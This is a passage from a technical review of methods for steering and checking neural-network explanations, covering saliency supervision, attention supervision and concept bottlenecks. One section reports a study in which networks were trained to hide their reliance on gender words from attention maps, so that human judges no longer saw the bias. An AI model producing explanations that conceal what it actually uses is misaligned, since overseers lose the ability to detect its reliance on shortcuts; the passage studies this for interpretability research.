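| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

To mask the inputs, Viviano and colleagues shuffled all the pixels outside the mask during training, then tested the network on intact images. Their own method, ActDiff, trains on intact images but penalises any difference between the network's internal representations of the intact and shuffled versions. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalise gradients outside the mask.

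On pneumonia, ActDiff generalised best, although its maps agreed with the radiologists' boxes slightly less than the ordinary network's did. GradMask had the best maps but performed no better than guessing, which is an AUC of 0.5 and still a large improvement on 0.20. The network may still have learned something about pneumonia, because relying on the disease raises the AUC while relying on the shortcut lowers it, and the two effects may have cancelled out. In the enlarged-heart task, training on masked inputs gave the highest AUC, but its maps still highlighted the shoulders, outside the mask.

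A map can remain off target after masked training because the network can use the whole image again at test time. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned from inside the mask also respond to similar patterns outside it. In an artificial version of the task, networks had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two, and a box in the corner indicated the answer. Masking hid the box from one network during training. That network generalised well, but its maps still marked the box.

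When the researchers removed the link between view and disease, however, ActDiff and masked training did worse on pneumonia than ordinary training, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.50 compared with 0.76. Presumably, either the tissue outside the boxes held useful evidence or the networks performed badly on intact images after learning from shuffled ones.

Viviano and colleagues now doubt that saliency maps can reveal whether a network has learned a shortcut. They caution that this may not hold more widely, since they used small samples and severe shifts. They also point out that a shortcut may lie partly inside the mask, and in real X-rays nobody can say how much.

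### Three planted shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by building the shortcuts themselves. They pasted small Fashion-MNIST images of clothing, such as shirts and shoes, at random positions on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The network had to identify which of ten classes the clothing belonged to. The shortcut was one of three cues to the class: a coloured square in the upper left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the entire image. In the training data, the shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. A fourth version of the dataset had no shortcut.

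They trained two networks, a ResNet-18 from scratch and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a large collection of photographs. They steered each with the four kinds of loss from VisFIS, first separately and then together. For the sufficiency loss, they showed the network the clothing on a plain background of average colour. For the uncertainty loss, they covered the clothing with a circle. They then tested each network twice, once with the shortcut as in training and once with the shortcut assigned at random, so that it matched the class only 10% of the time. The unsteered networks used the shortcuts as intended. As the link between the shortcut and the class became stronger, their accuracy rose on the first test and fell on the second.

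Accuracy on images with random shortcuts shows that a network relies on something better, but not what. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore also tested the networks on images that contained only the clothing and images that contained only the shortcut. They define

foreground preference = accuracy on clothing only − accuracy on shortcut only.

A network that names 60% of the items from the clothing and 90% from the shortcut has a foreground preference of −30 points. If steering changes these accuracies to 75% and 50%, the preference rises to +25 points. The preference would also rise, to +20 points, if the accuracies fell to 40% and 20%, but the network would then be worse at its task. Both accuracies therefore need to be reported alongside the difference. The uncertainty loss sometimes lowered both in this way.

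The sufficiency loss, which trains the model on clothing-only images, changed behaviour most effectively. Its average gain on the random-shortcut test reached 4.8 percentage points. The gains were clearest with corner squares and strongly linked backgrounds, where foreground preference also rose. The two losses that constrain the map raised the share of saliency inside the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. None of the losses helped noticeably when there was no shortcut to unlearn. Results for the ViT were similar, but the improvements were smaller because it was better to begin with.

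Foreground preference somewhat favours the sufficiency loss, because the clothing-only test images have the same plain background as the images this loss trains on. Some of the rise in clothing-only accuracy could come from training on plain backgrounds. That can't explain the gains on the random-shortcut test, which uses intact photographs.

Even the 14-point gain in agreement depended partly on the explanation method. Dembinsky and colleagues trained the networks on plain gradient maps, then computed explanations in six ways. Agreement improved most for gradients and two related methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input. It improved less, and less consistently, for SHAP, LIME and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the effect. These three alter the input, so they reflect how the network behaves when parts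 are missing. If steering had changed what the network relies on as much as it changed the gradients, all six should have improved by similar amounts.

The results conflict with those of Ying and colleagues, who found that the alignment loss alone raised accuracy more than the sufficiency loss did. No experiment has isolated the reason, but it may be the type of input. A network that receives a short list of objects has only a few inputs to rely on, so a gradient for each object may describe its behaviour better than a gradient for each pixel. Ying and colleagues warn that their conclusions may hold only for inputs of that kind. The losses also combined well in their experiments, while in those of Dembinsky and colleagues the four together sometimes did worse than the sufficiency loss alone.

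### Why masking fails on colour casts

Cutting out a shirt and placing it on a plain background removes a coloured square in the corner completely and the background photograph almost completely. The network can then lower its loss only by learning the shirt's shape and texture, as the two-number network had to learn the lesion. But a colour cast tints the shirt as well as the background, so it remains in the cut-out. If 95% of shirts have a red tint, the network can still learn to rely on that tint from the masked training images.

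Constraining the map has the same weakness. Dembinsky and colleagues found that the losses that constrain it came closer to the sufficiency loss on colour casts, but mostly because the sufficiency loss lost its advantage. Randomly changing the tint during training would break the link directly, but someone would first have to know that the tint was the problem, whereas masking only requires knowing where the relevant object is.

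### Why faithfulness scores can fall while reliance improves

When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, the sufficiency loss made the ResNet-18 more accurate on the random-shortcut test and raised its foreground preference, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods.

The score compares two deletion sequences. One removes the highest-ranked pixels first and the other removes the lowest-ranked first, in steps of 5% of the image, replacing them with the average colour. After step *i*, *Mᵢ* is 1 if the network still predicts the original class in the first sequence and 0 if it doesn't, and *Lᵢ* is the same for the second sequence. With *n* steps, the score is

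Σ (*Lᵢ* − *Mᵢ*) × ((*n* − *i* + 1)/*n*)³.

The cubed factor makes the first few steps count most. Suppose an unsteered network uses only a corner square that covers less than 5% of the image, and the map ranks the square first. Removing the square changes the prediction at the first step, while removing the lowest-ranked pixels first changes nothing until the last step. With 20 steps, the score is 5.5. Now suppose steering makes the network use the shirt, and the new map ranks the shirt's pixels first. A shirt with a few holes is still recognisable, so the prediction might not change until the fifth step. The score drops to 2.3, although both maps in this invented example are faithful. The unsteered network's explanation scores higher because a small shortcut is easier to delete.

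Dembinsky and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the ResNet-18 trained on images whose corner squares matched the class 95% of the time. After training with all four losses, its accuracy on random shortcuts, its foreground preference and its agreement all improved, but its faithfulness score fell. They think the map shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour did. If the network still depends a little on the square and its map no longer shows that dependence, the map really has become less faithful, even though the network has improved.

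The score alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Erasing only the corner square from the test images and rerunning the steered network would test them directly. If its predictions rarely changed, the lower score would mostly reflect how hard a shirt is to delete. Frequent changes would mean that the map leaves out evidence the network relies on.

### What limits the comparison

Pasted clothing and coloured squares are much simpler than a scan. The researchers knew exactly which pixels held the object, and they designed the images so that everything else was irrelevant. Neither condition is guaranteed for a lesion mask on a brain scan, and the pneumonia results show how much performance can drop when masked training removes useful context.

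The accuracy gains are also somewhat overstated. For each loss and dataset, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five steering strengths and reported the one with the best accuracy on the random-shortcut test. Picking the best of five on the test set can make even a useless loss look slightly helpful, which matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8. Choosing the strength this way also requires data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and a hospital with such data could use it to detect the shortcut directly. For the combined method, they reused the strengths chosen for the separate losses, so a joint search might have found a better balance.

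## Supervising attention weights

A network uses its attention weights to compute its answer, whereas a saliency map is computed afterward. Training the weights to match human annotations therefore changes part of the computation, and it avoids the second derivatives that training on gradient maps requires. It doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the annotated words, because a weight applies to a position. The vector at that position may carry information from elsewhere, as in the invented scan whose lesion patch held the marker's value.

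### The loss and its targets

An attention layer gives position *i* the weight

*aᵢ* = exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*),

where *q* is the query vector, *kᵢ* is the key vector at that position and *d* is the length of these vectors. The layer's output is Σ*aᵢvᵢ*, where *vᵢ* is the content at position *i*. (Some networks compute the scores inside the exponentials differently.) To supervise the weights, Choi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More*, add a cross-entropy term to the training objective:

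total loss = task loss − *μ* Σ*tᵢ* log *aᵢ*.

Here *tᵢ* is the target weight and *μ* sets how much the attention term counts. The targets must add up to one, but annotators only mark words or leave them unmarked. Choi and colleagues therefore assign 1 to each marked word and 0 to each unmarked word, multiply these values by a constant (usually 3) and apply a softmax.

One of their examples is the restaurant review "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick", which is negative overall. If an annotator marks only "crowded", its target attention is 0.67 and the other ten words get 0.03 each. If a model puts 0.6 of its attention on "quick" and 0.04 on every other word, the attention term is 3.13 (with *μ* = 1). Moving the 0.6 to "crowded" lowers the term to 1.41, close to the minimum of 1.40.

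Marking words in every training text is expensive. For sentiment, Choi and colleagues took their marked words from a public dictionary of emotionally loaded terms. Other researchers have used readers' eye movements instead of explicit labels. Radiologists' gaze can also supply attention targets for scans. A model that matches their gaze could still base its diagnosis on something else. Researchers can test for this by covering the regions the radiologists looked at and rerunning the model.

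A dictionary marks "quick" and "crowded" in every review where they appear, regardless of which one matters. Choi and colleagues correct for this during training by setting the attention on one marked word to zero, rescaling the other weights and recomputing the prediction. If the prediction hardly changes, they halve the word's mark. They retrain the model after checking the whole training set. On the IMDb film review dataset, accuracy was 88.1% without supervision, 89.3% with the dictionary and 90.1% with the correction.

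Supervision also brought the attention weights closer to the scores from C-Shapley, a method that rates words by their average contribution across combinations of neighbouring words. The divergence fell from 52.6 to 12.7 with the dictionary and to 8.9 with the correction. This is some evidence of greater faithfulness, but the measure penalises near-zero weights very heavily. The softmax gives even unmarked words a small target weight, so much of the drop may come from spreading the attention more evenly.

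### One sentence pair

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a first sentence, the premise, implies a second one, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, give this example:

- Premise: "Wet brown dog swims towards camera."
- Hypothesis: "A dog is sleeping in his bed."

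The correct answer is contradiction, and an annotator explained that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims. Apart from common function words, the explanation shares "dog" and "swims" with the premise, and "dog" and "sleeping" with the hypothesis. Each of these four positions gets a target of 0.25 and every other position gets 0. The annotators also highlighted words directly, and the final targets average the two sources.

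Stacey and colleagues used squared error because it worked better than the alternative they tried. Suppose an attention head puts 0.5 on the full stop, 0.1 on each of the four target positions and 0.1 on "camera". Its loss is 0.5² + 4 × 0.15² + 0.1² = 0.35. If it instead puts 0.2 on each target position and 0.2 on the full stop, the loss falls to 0.05.

They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on about 550,000 sentence pairs, using 25 random seeds. They supervised three of the 12 attention heads in the last layer, because supervising all 12 helped less. As a control, they shuffled the targets within each sentence. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

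| Test set | No supervision | Human targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, the dataset used for training | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| Hard subset of SNLI | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MNLI, a different dataset | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |

The gains are small but statistically significant. Accuracy also rose by 1.6 points on HANS, a set of examples designed so that simple grammatical rules of thumb fail, but not on ANLI, a very difficult set. This method depends on what people marked, unlike the visual question answering methods that gained just as much from random annotations. Shuffling within each sentence doesn't change the balance of attention between premise and hypothesis, so a shift towards the premise can't explain the gain by itself.

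Supervision improved agreement with human annotators much more than it improved accuracy. When Stacey and colleagues used the supervised heads to predict which words annotators had highlighted, the F1 score rose from 49.8% to 69.1% for the hypothesis. For the premise it rose from almost zero to 56.9%, because the unsupervised heads had placed most of their attention elsewhere. In the layer below the supervised one, the share of attention on the premise also rose, from 31% to 55%, although nobody had trained that layer's attention weights directly.

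It is less clear what the model relied on. The hard subset contains pairs that a model given only the hypothesis gets wrong, so the gain there is indirect evidence that the supervised model makes more use of both sentences. It doesn't show that the answer depends on "swims" in particular. Testing that would require deleting or replacing the word and rerunning the model. Stacey and colleagues call the supervised attention more interpretable, but they report no such test.

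### Three ways to get attention that people recognise

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) compares human supervision with two methods that need no human annotation. Regularisation penalises attention spread over many words. Semi-supervision trains the weights towards targets from a simple rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives. The rule is sensible because these made up 73% of the words that annotators highlighted in the inference data. The models were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with an attention layer on top.

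Human supervision and regularisation both improved agreement on all three datasets, which covered inference, hate speech and restaurant reviews. The rule-based targets helped with inference and reviews but made little difference for hate speech, where the same word can be hateful or harmless depending on its context. On the reviews, they outperformed human supervision in some settings. Regularisation was the most fragile method. In one inference example, strong regularisation left attention on only one word in each sentence ("with" and "rug"). At that strength, the F-score for the inference task fell from 0.815 to about 0.793.

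Human supervision also lowered performance on natural language inference, although Stacey and colleagues had improved it with annotations from the same source. Nguyen and colleagues blame the highlighting instructions, which led annotators to skip words that appear in both sentences. Stacey and colleagues also used the written explanations, which include skipped words such as "dog". This may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different networks and losses.

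Adding recurrent layers reduced agreement under all three methods, even as classification improved. Deeper networks mix information between words more thoroughly, so there is less to gain from attending to one position over another. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement and task performance but not faithfulness, so their study can't show whether a more recognisable attention map is also more accurate.

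### The dispute over whether attention explains

The best-known argument about faithfulness concerns unsupervised attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested mainly bidirectional LSTMs on classification, question answering and inference. They first ranked words by attention weight and compared that ranking with rankings by two other measures of importance, the gradient and the change in the output when they removed the word. On IMDb, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In a simpler network whose word vectors don't exchange information, it was about 0.65. Gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other better than either did with the LSTM's attention.

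"Attention is not Explanation" next changed the weights directly, keeping the trained network and its word vectors fixed. One experiment shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and recorded the output. Another searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model gave a positive rating a probability of 0.01 in both cases.

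Changing attention weights measures the effect of the weights, which can differ a great deal from the effect of the words. Suppose a text has three positions, and the classifier would compute a logit of 3.9, 4.0 or 4.1 if it attended only to the first, second or third. Any attention weights then produce a logit between 3.9 and 4.1, and a probability between 98.0% and 98.4%. The weights hardly matter because the vectors at the three positions hold nearly the same information. Yet all three vectors might depend on the word "waste", and deleting it from the text could reverse the answer.

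The exceptions fit this account. In the task of finding diabetic patients from hospital discharge notes, shuffling the attention considerably changed the output for patients the model had identified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those notes are strong evidence of diabetes, which the model loses when it no longer attends to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the weights Jain and Wallace invented. A trained attention layer computes its weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Replacing the weights separately for each text produces combinations that no model has generated. They also argue that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. Jain and Wallace acknowledge part of this, noting that the attention layer might be unlikely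 to produce their alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. When they trained networks with equal weights on every word, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news datasets. They dropped both news datasets, because changing the weights can't reveal much if the network does about as well with equal weights. They also retrained the original model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for that group less surprising.

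They then trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On IMDb, one such network had clearly different attention and reached an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. But the differences were harder to achieve than when Jain and Wallace changed each text's weights separately. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference.

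Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the original attention weights carried useful information by giving them to a simple network that processes each word separately. They kept these weights fixed and trained only the rest of the network. The table shows the network's F1 score with each source of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
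| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly identify words that help with the task, and the alternative ones mostly don't. The exception is the other medical dataset, on types of anaemia, where the two did equally well. However, the simple network is a different model from the LSTM, so a word can be informative for it without being what the LSTM used.

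The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace can conclude that a heat map of attention doesn't establish why a model gave its answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter can still conclude that trained attention is far from arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter also advise caution to anyone who looks to attention weights for the one faithful account of a model's decision.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

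Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) come closest to testing attention supervision in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, because they also added an attention term to the training objective. Their term discouraged attention to chosen words that the model needed for its task. They kept the data and labels the same and trained the whole network.

In one task, the network had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. An ordinary LSTM put 50.3% of its attention on words that reveal gender and was 96.4% accurate. After the extra training, these words received less than 0.01% of the attention, and accuracy was 96.7%. Networks trained without the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the network was evidently still using them. Three graduate students then judged whether gender had influenced the predictions. They said yes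 for 66% of the biographies when they saw the original attention, and for none when they saw the new attention.

The networks had two main ways to keep using words that received little attention. An LSTM can move information about a word into its neighbours' vectors before the attention layer. On a task where pronouns determined the label, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, and the LSTM still got over 99% of the answers right. A simpler network that can't move information between words dropped to about 50%. It had instead compensated for the small weights by enlarging the pronouns' vectors, since a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on one of length 2.

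| Experiment | Changed | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace: shuffling and search | Attention weights, separately for each text | Word vectors and all trained parameters |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter: simple network | The network that uses the weights | The original attention weights |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter: imitation | All parameters, through training | The predictions to imitate |
| Pruthi and colleagues | All parameters, through training | Data, labels and the words to avoid |

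The experiment by Pruthi and colleagues shows that a network can meet a training target for its attention while still relying on other words. It doesn't show how often this happens when people supervise attention in good faith. Pruthi and colleagues chose words that the network needed for accuracy, so the two parts of the objective conflicted. In the sentence pair about the dog, the two parts are compatible, because "swims" and "sleeping" settle the answer. The risk is greatest when the data contain a strong shortcut, because using the shortcut still improves accuracy, whatever the network's attention highlights. This is also the situation in which people most want steering to work.

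Even with that incentive, hiding the words sometimes reduced accuracy. An LSTM judging film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached fell from 76.9% to 61.0% accuracy when it stopped attending to the review, while BERT stayed above 90%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to hide the words and stay accurate.

### When an attended word counts against the answer

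Attention weights can't be negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Suppose a model gives a restaurant review a 0.70 probability of being negative. The review mentions "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model attends most to "good". If removing "good" raises the probability to 0.85, the word was evidence against a negative rating, and a reader who takes it as the reason for that rating is mistaken.

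Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turn this into a test. Let *x*\* be the feature with the largest explanation score in absolute value, let *w*(*x*\*) be that score, and let *p* be the probability of the predicted class. They compute

Δ = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *x*\*)

and count a violation if *w*(*x*\*) and Δ have opposite signs. In the invented review, Δ is −0.15 and the attention weight is positive, so this is a violation. They removed features in three ways and averaged the results: deleting the feature, blocking attention to it or replacing it with a neutral token. The table shows the share of violations on restaurant reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about photographs (VQA 2.0).

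| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

The gradient measures how much the output changes when the attention weight changes slightly, so multiplying the weight by it adds information about how the rest of the network uses that position. Liu and colleagues emphasise the benefit of knowing the gradient's sign. But multiplying by the gradient's size alone, which leaves every score positive, also removed a large share of the violations, so some of the improvement must come from choosing a more influential feature.

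The test ignores the size of the effect and covers only the top feature. If removing that feature changed the probability only by random noise, the signs would disagree about half the time, so the 40% on photographs is not far from what a feature with no real influence would produce. But the test can detect violations that other scores miss. On one of the networks for questions about photographs, sufficiency and comprehensiveness were nearly the same whether an explanation had many violations or few. Both scores remove or keep many features at once, which can hide one feature with the wrong sign.

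Violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to their text classifiers, and Nguyen and colleagues similarly found less agreement in deeper networks. Supervision doesn't solve the problem of signs. A sentiment dictionary marks both "quick" and "crowded" in the earlier review, so training raises attention on both, even though one counts against the correct answer.

### Attention in clinical time-series models

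*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether attention makes explanations more faithful for models that read hospital records over time. The models predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, from diagnosis codes and laboratory results. For each task, the researchers trained three models without supervising attention: StageNet, which is recurrent; a transformer; and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

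They scored each explanation by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), so higher scores are better. The most successful method weights the attention maps by their gradients, as Chefer and colleagues proposed in 2021. It applies only to the two models with attention, so the comparison covers six combinations of model and task. It beat random scores in all six and Integrated Gradients in four, and ran about 15 times as fast as Integrated Gradients.

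Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful basis for explanations "when leveraged properly", and they recommend adding attention layers to recurrent models. The first conclusion agrees with the sign test, in which attention also did far better once multiplied by gradients. They did not test raw attention weights on their own, so the conclusion doesn't extend to those. The win counts are not enough to support the recommendation, because they compare explanation methods on the same model and don't show whether adding attention made a model easier to explain. DeepLIFT, a method that traces changes in activation back through the layers, did worse than random scores in three of its nine combinations, all of them involving models with attention.

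The added layer had little effect on most measures of performance. For ketoacidosis, however, F1 fell from 0.168 to 0.057, while the area under the precision-recall curve stayed at about 0.08. Unlike F1, that area doesn't depend on a single decision threshold, so the layer may have shifted the model's scores relative to the threshold more than it changed how well the model ranked patients.

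## Forcing decisions through named concepts

An attention layer can put its weight on the right words while information from other words still reaches the answer. In a concept bottleneck, the final classifier receives only the concept scores, so information can't bypass them at the last step.

### Training a bottleneck and correcting its scores

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts of a bottleneck: the network *g*, which scores the concepts, and the network *f*, which turns the scores into a prediction, here a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3. Independent training fits *g* to radiologists' concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to the true labels. Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

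label loss + *λ* × concept loss,

where the label loss measures errors in the grade and the concept loss measures errors in the scores.

The value of *λ* sets the weight of the concept loss in training. Suppose one version of the network has a label loss of 0.50 and a concept loss of 0.10, and a second has 0.40 and 0.30. With *λ* = 1 the totals are 0.60 and 0.70, so training favours the first version, which predicts the named concepts more accurately. With *λ* = 0.01 the totals are 0.501 and 0.403, so training favours the second.

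The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee task. The root mean square error was 0.42 grades with joint or sequential training and 0.44 with independent training or an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for sequential and independent training.

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concept scores with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on knee X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model trained on knee X-rays with *λ* = 0.01, because its scores matched the concepts less well.

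Overwriting a concept score is a clean intervention test of *f*, because *f* has no other input. A network that predicts concepts alongside the diagnosis doesn't allow this test, because changing its concept scores doesn't affect the diagnosis. But overwriting a score doesn't show whether the score named "bone spurs" tracks bone spurs. High concept accuracy is some evidence that it does, but Koh and colleagues note that a model can achieve it through spurious correlations if the validation data contain them too.

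### Two ways to see leakage

Suppose a bottleneck has a single concept, "bone spurs", and a score above 0.5 is reported as "present". In a group of patients who all have spurs, the network gives 0.61 to those with moderate arthritis and 0.69 to those with severe arthritis. The final classifier computes the logit for "severe" as 100 × (score − 0.65), which gives −4 for the moderate cases and 4 for the severe ones, or probabilities of 2% and 98%. The radiologist reads the same explanation for every patient, "bone spurs present". The diagnosis depends on the 0.08 difference between the scores, which the concept's name doesn't describe.

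Corrections then cause errors as well. If a radiologist looks at a moderate case and correctly confirms the spurs by setting the score to 1, the logit jumps to 35 and the model wrongly diagnoses severe arthritis with near certainty.

Leakage can also show up as accuracy that the concepts can't account for. Suppose that 85% of patients with spurs have severe arthritis and 85% of those without spurs don't. Even a perfect rule that knows only whether spurs are present is then right 85% of the time. If the bottleneck reaches 92%, the other seven points must come from something else. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this excess as their definition of leakage:

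leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

Here the result is 0.07. A result of zero wouldn't rule out leakage, because a model that recognises spurs badly might use leaked information to raise its accuracy from 70% to 80%. On real data, researchers also have to estimate the best possible accuracy.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure each score separately, following earlier work. They use mutual information, *I*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With *c* for the true concept, *ĉ* for its score, *y* for the label and *H*(*y*) for the uncertainty about the label, task leakage is

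max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

In the group where everyone has spurs, the true concept carries no information about severity. If moderate and severe cases are equally common, the score carries one bit of information about severity, the maximum possible, so task leakage is 1. A similar formula for pairs of concepts measures inter-concept leakage, which occurs when, for example, the score for "bone spurs" also contains information about joint space narrowing.

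### One concept at a time

The knee data contain a real version of the first example. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained bottlenecks with one concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for that concept. The table gives the typical error in the grade. The middle column averages their results for the ten concepts.

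| Input to the final classifier | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

After joint training, a single concept score predicts the grade far better than the concept's true value does. For one concept, the error was 0.44 using the score and 0.80 using the true value, so the score must carry other information about the grade. It can do this because the true value is one of a few whole numbers, while the score can also fall anywhere between them.

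Sequential training also does slightly better than using the true values, so some leakage arises even when *g* is never trained on the grade. A score of 1.4 may reflect an X-ray between levels 1 and 2, a detail the radiologist's whole number leaves out.

With all ten concepts, the joint model's error is 0.42, far above the 0.16 achievable with the true concept values, so a measure based on excess performance would detect no leakage. The one-concept results show that joint training can cause heavy leakage when the concepts are weak predictors of the grade. They don't show how much the ten-concept model leaks, because leakage would improve its predictions less.

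### Which part of the image a score responds to

Margeloiu and colleagues also computed saliency maps for individual concept scores on the bird photographs. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three gradient-based methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The same happened with both joint and independent training, so the label's influence on the concept scores can't be the only cause. All the examples came from training images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly.

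They concluded that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but warned that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to bottlenecks. A gradient map can miss what a network uses, so these maps are weaker evidence than the one-concept experiment. Painting out the legs and checking whether the "leg colour" score changed would have been a more direct test.

This is probably because the concept labels are species-wide, so a network can work out the leg colour by recognising the species from its head. Labels that describe what each image shows would remedy this. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that when bottlenecks are trained on synthetic images and chest X-rays that contain the visual features the concepts name, the concept scores can correspond to the matching parts of the image.

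Scores that depend on the whole bird may still be better than ones that depend on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for joint and independent bottlenecks. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so during training the concept appears against many backgrounds and no single one predicts it well. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to have this effect. The bottlenecks' error rate was also roughly double their rate on the original photographs, which suggests that the backgrounds still influenced them considerably.

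### A bottleneck for mammograms

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to breast masses. The model first classifies the margin of the mass, a feature radiologists already use to judge whether a mass is dangerous, and then predicts malignancy. It learns from radiologists' margin labels and from finer annotations that mark the relevant parts of the image. To classify a new margin, it compares parts of the mammogram with examples it has learned.

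The model classified margins at least as accurately as an ordinary network trained on the same data. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), a companion paper, reports that the model also predicted malignancy about as well as a standard image classifier, although its final step uses only the margin scores. In the same paper, the regions the model highlighted matched a radiologist's hand-drawn maps better than those highlighted by existing methods did.

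That agreement is less informative than it looks, because annotations of the relevant regions also guided the training. Barnett and colleagues say that other methods highlight healthy tissue and confounding information, while theirs highlights the parts relevant to the classification. This claim is only about what the maps highlight. To test whether the margin score depends on the margin, someone would have to blur the margin, leave the rest of the mammogram intact and see whether the score changed, then repeat the test with the margin intact and the rest blurred.

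The malignancy result raises a separate question about leakage. The margin may contain most of the evidence that any network could extract from such a small dataset. Alternatively, the score for "spiculated" may run slightly higher on large masses, and the margin score would then give the final step information about size. Accuracy and agreement are compatible with both explanations. Comparing the model with a predictor that receives the radiologists' own margin labels would help to distinguish them, as it did for the knees.

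### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

Labelling every training image with concepts is expensive. A post-hoc bottleneck avoids this by freezing a trained network and learning only a conversion from its internal activations to concept scores, plus a new final classifier that uses those scores. The concept labels come either from a separate image collection or from a vision-language model that detects which concepts appear in each image.

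In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned conversion with random numbers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random "concepts" and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Real concept lists of the same length were only marginally more accurate.

High accuracy on the task is no evidence that the concept scores measure what their names describe. Suppose a network's last layer has activations *a* and *b*, and somebody arbitrarily names *a* + *b* "striped" and *a* − *b* "red". Half the sum of the two scores is *a* and half their difference is *b*, so the final classifier can recover both activations and do whatever the original network did. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the same for larger networks whose activations lie in a flat space of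 limited dimension. Even random scores are enough if there are at least as many of them as dimensions.

They tested the names directly on synthetic pictures of single objects in 36 classes, such as "red striped square", for which the true concepts are known. They tried two final classifiers on the same scores. One was trained on the scores in the usual way, and the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could succeed only if the scores measured the concepts they were named after. The table gives accuracy in percent.

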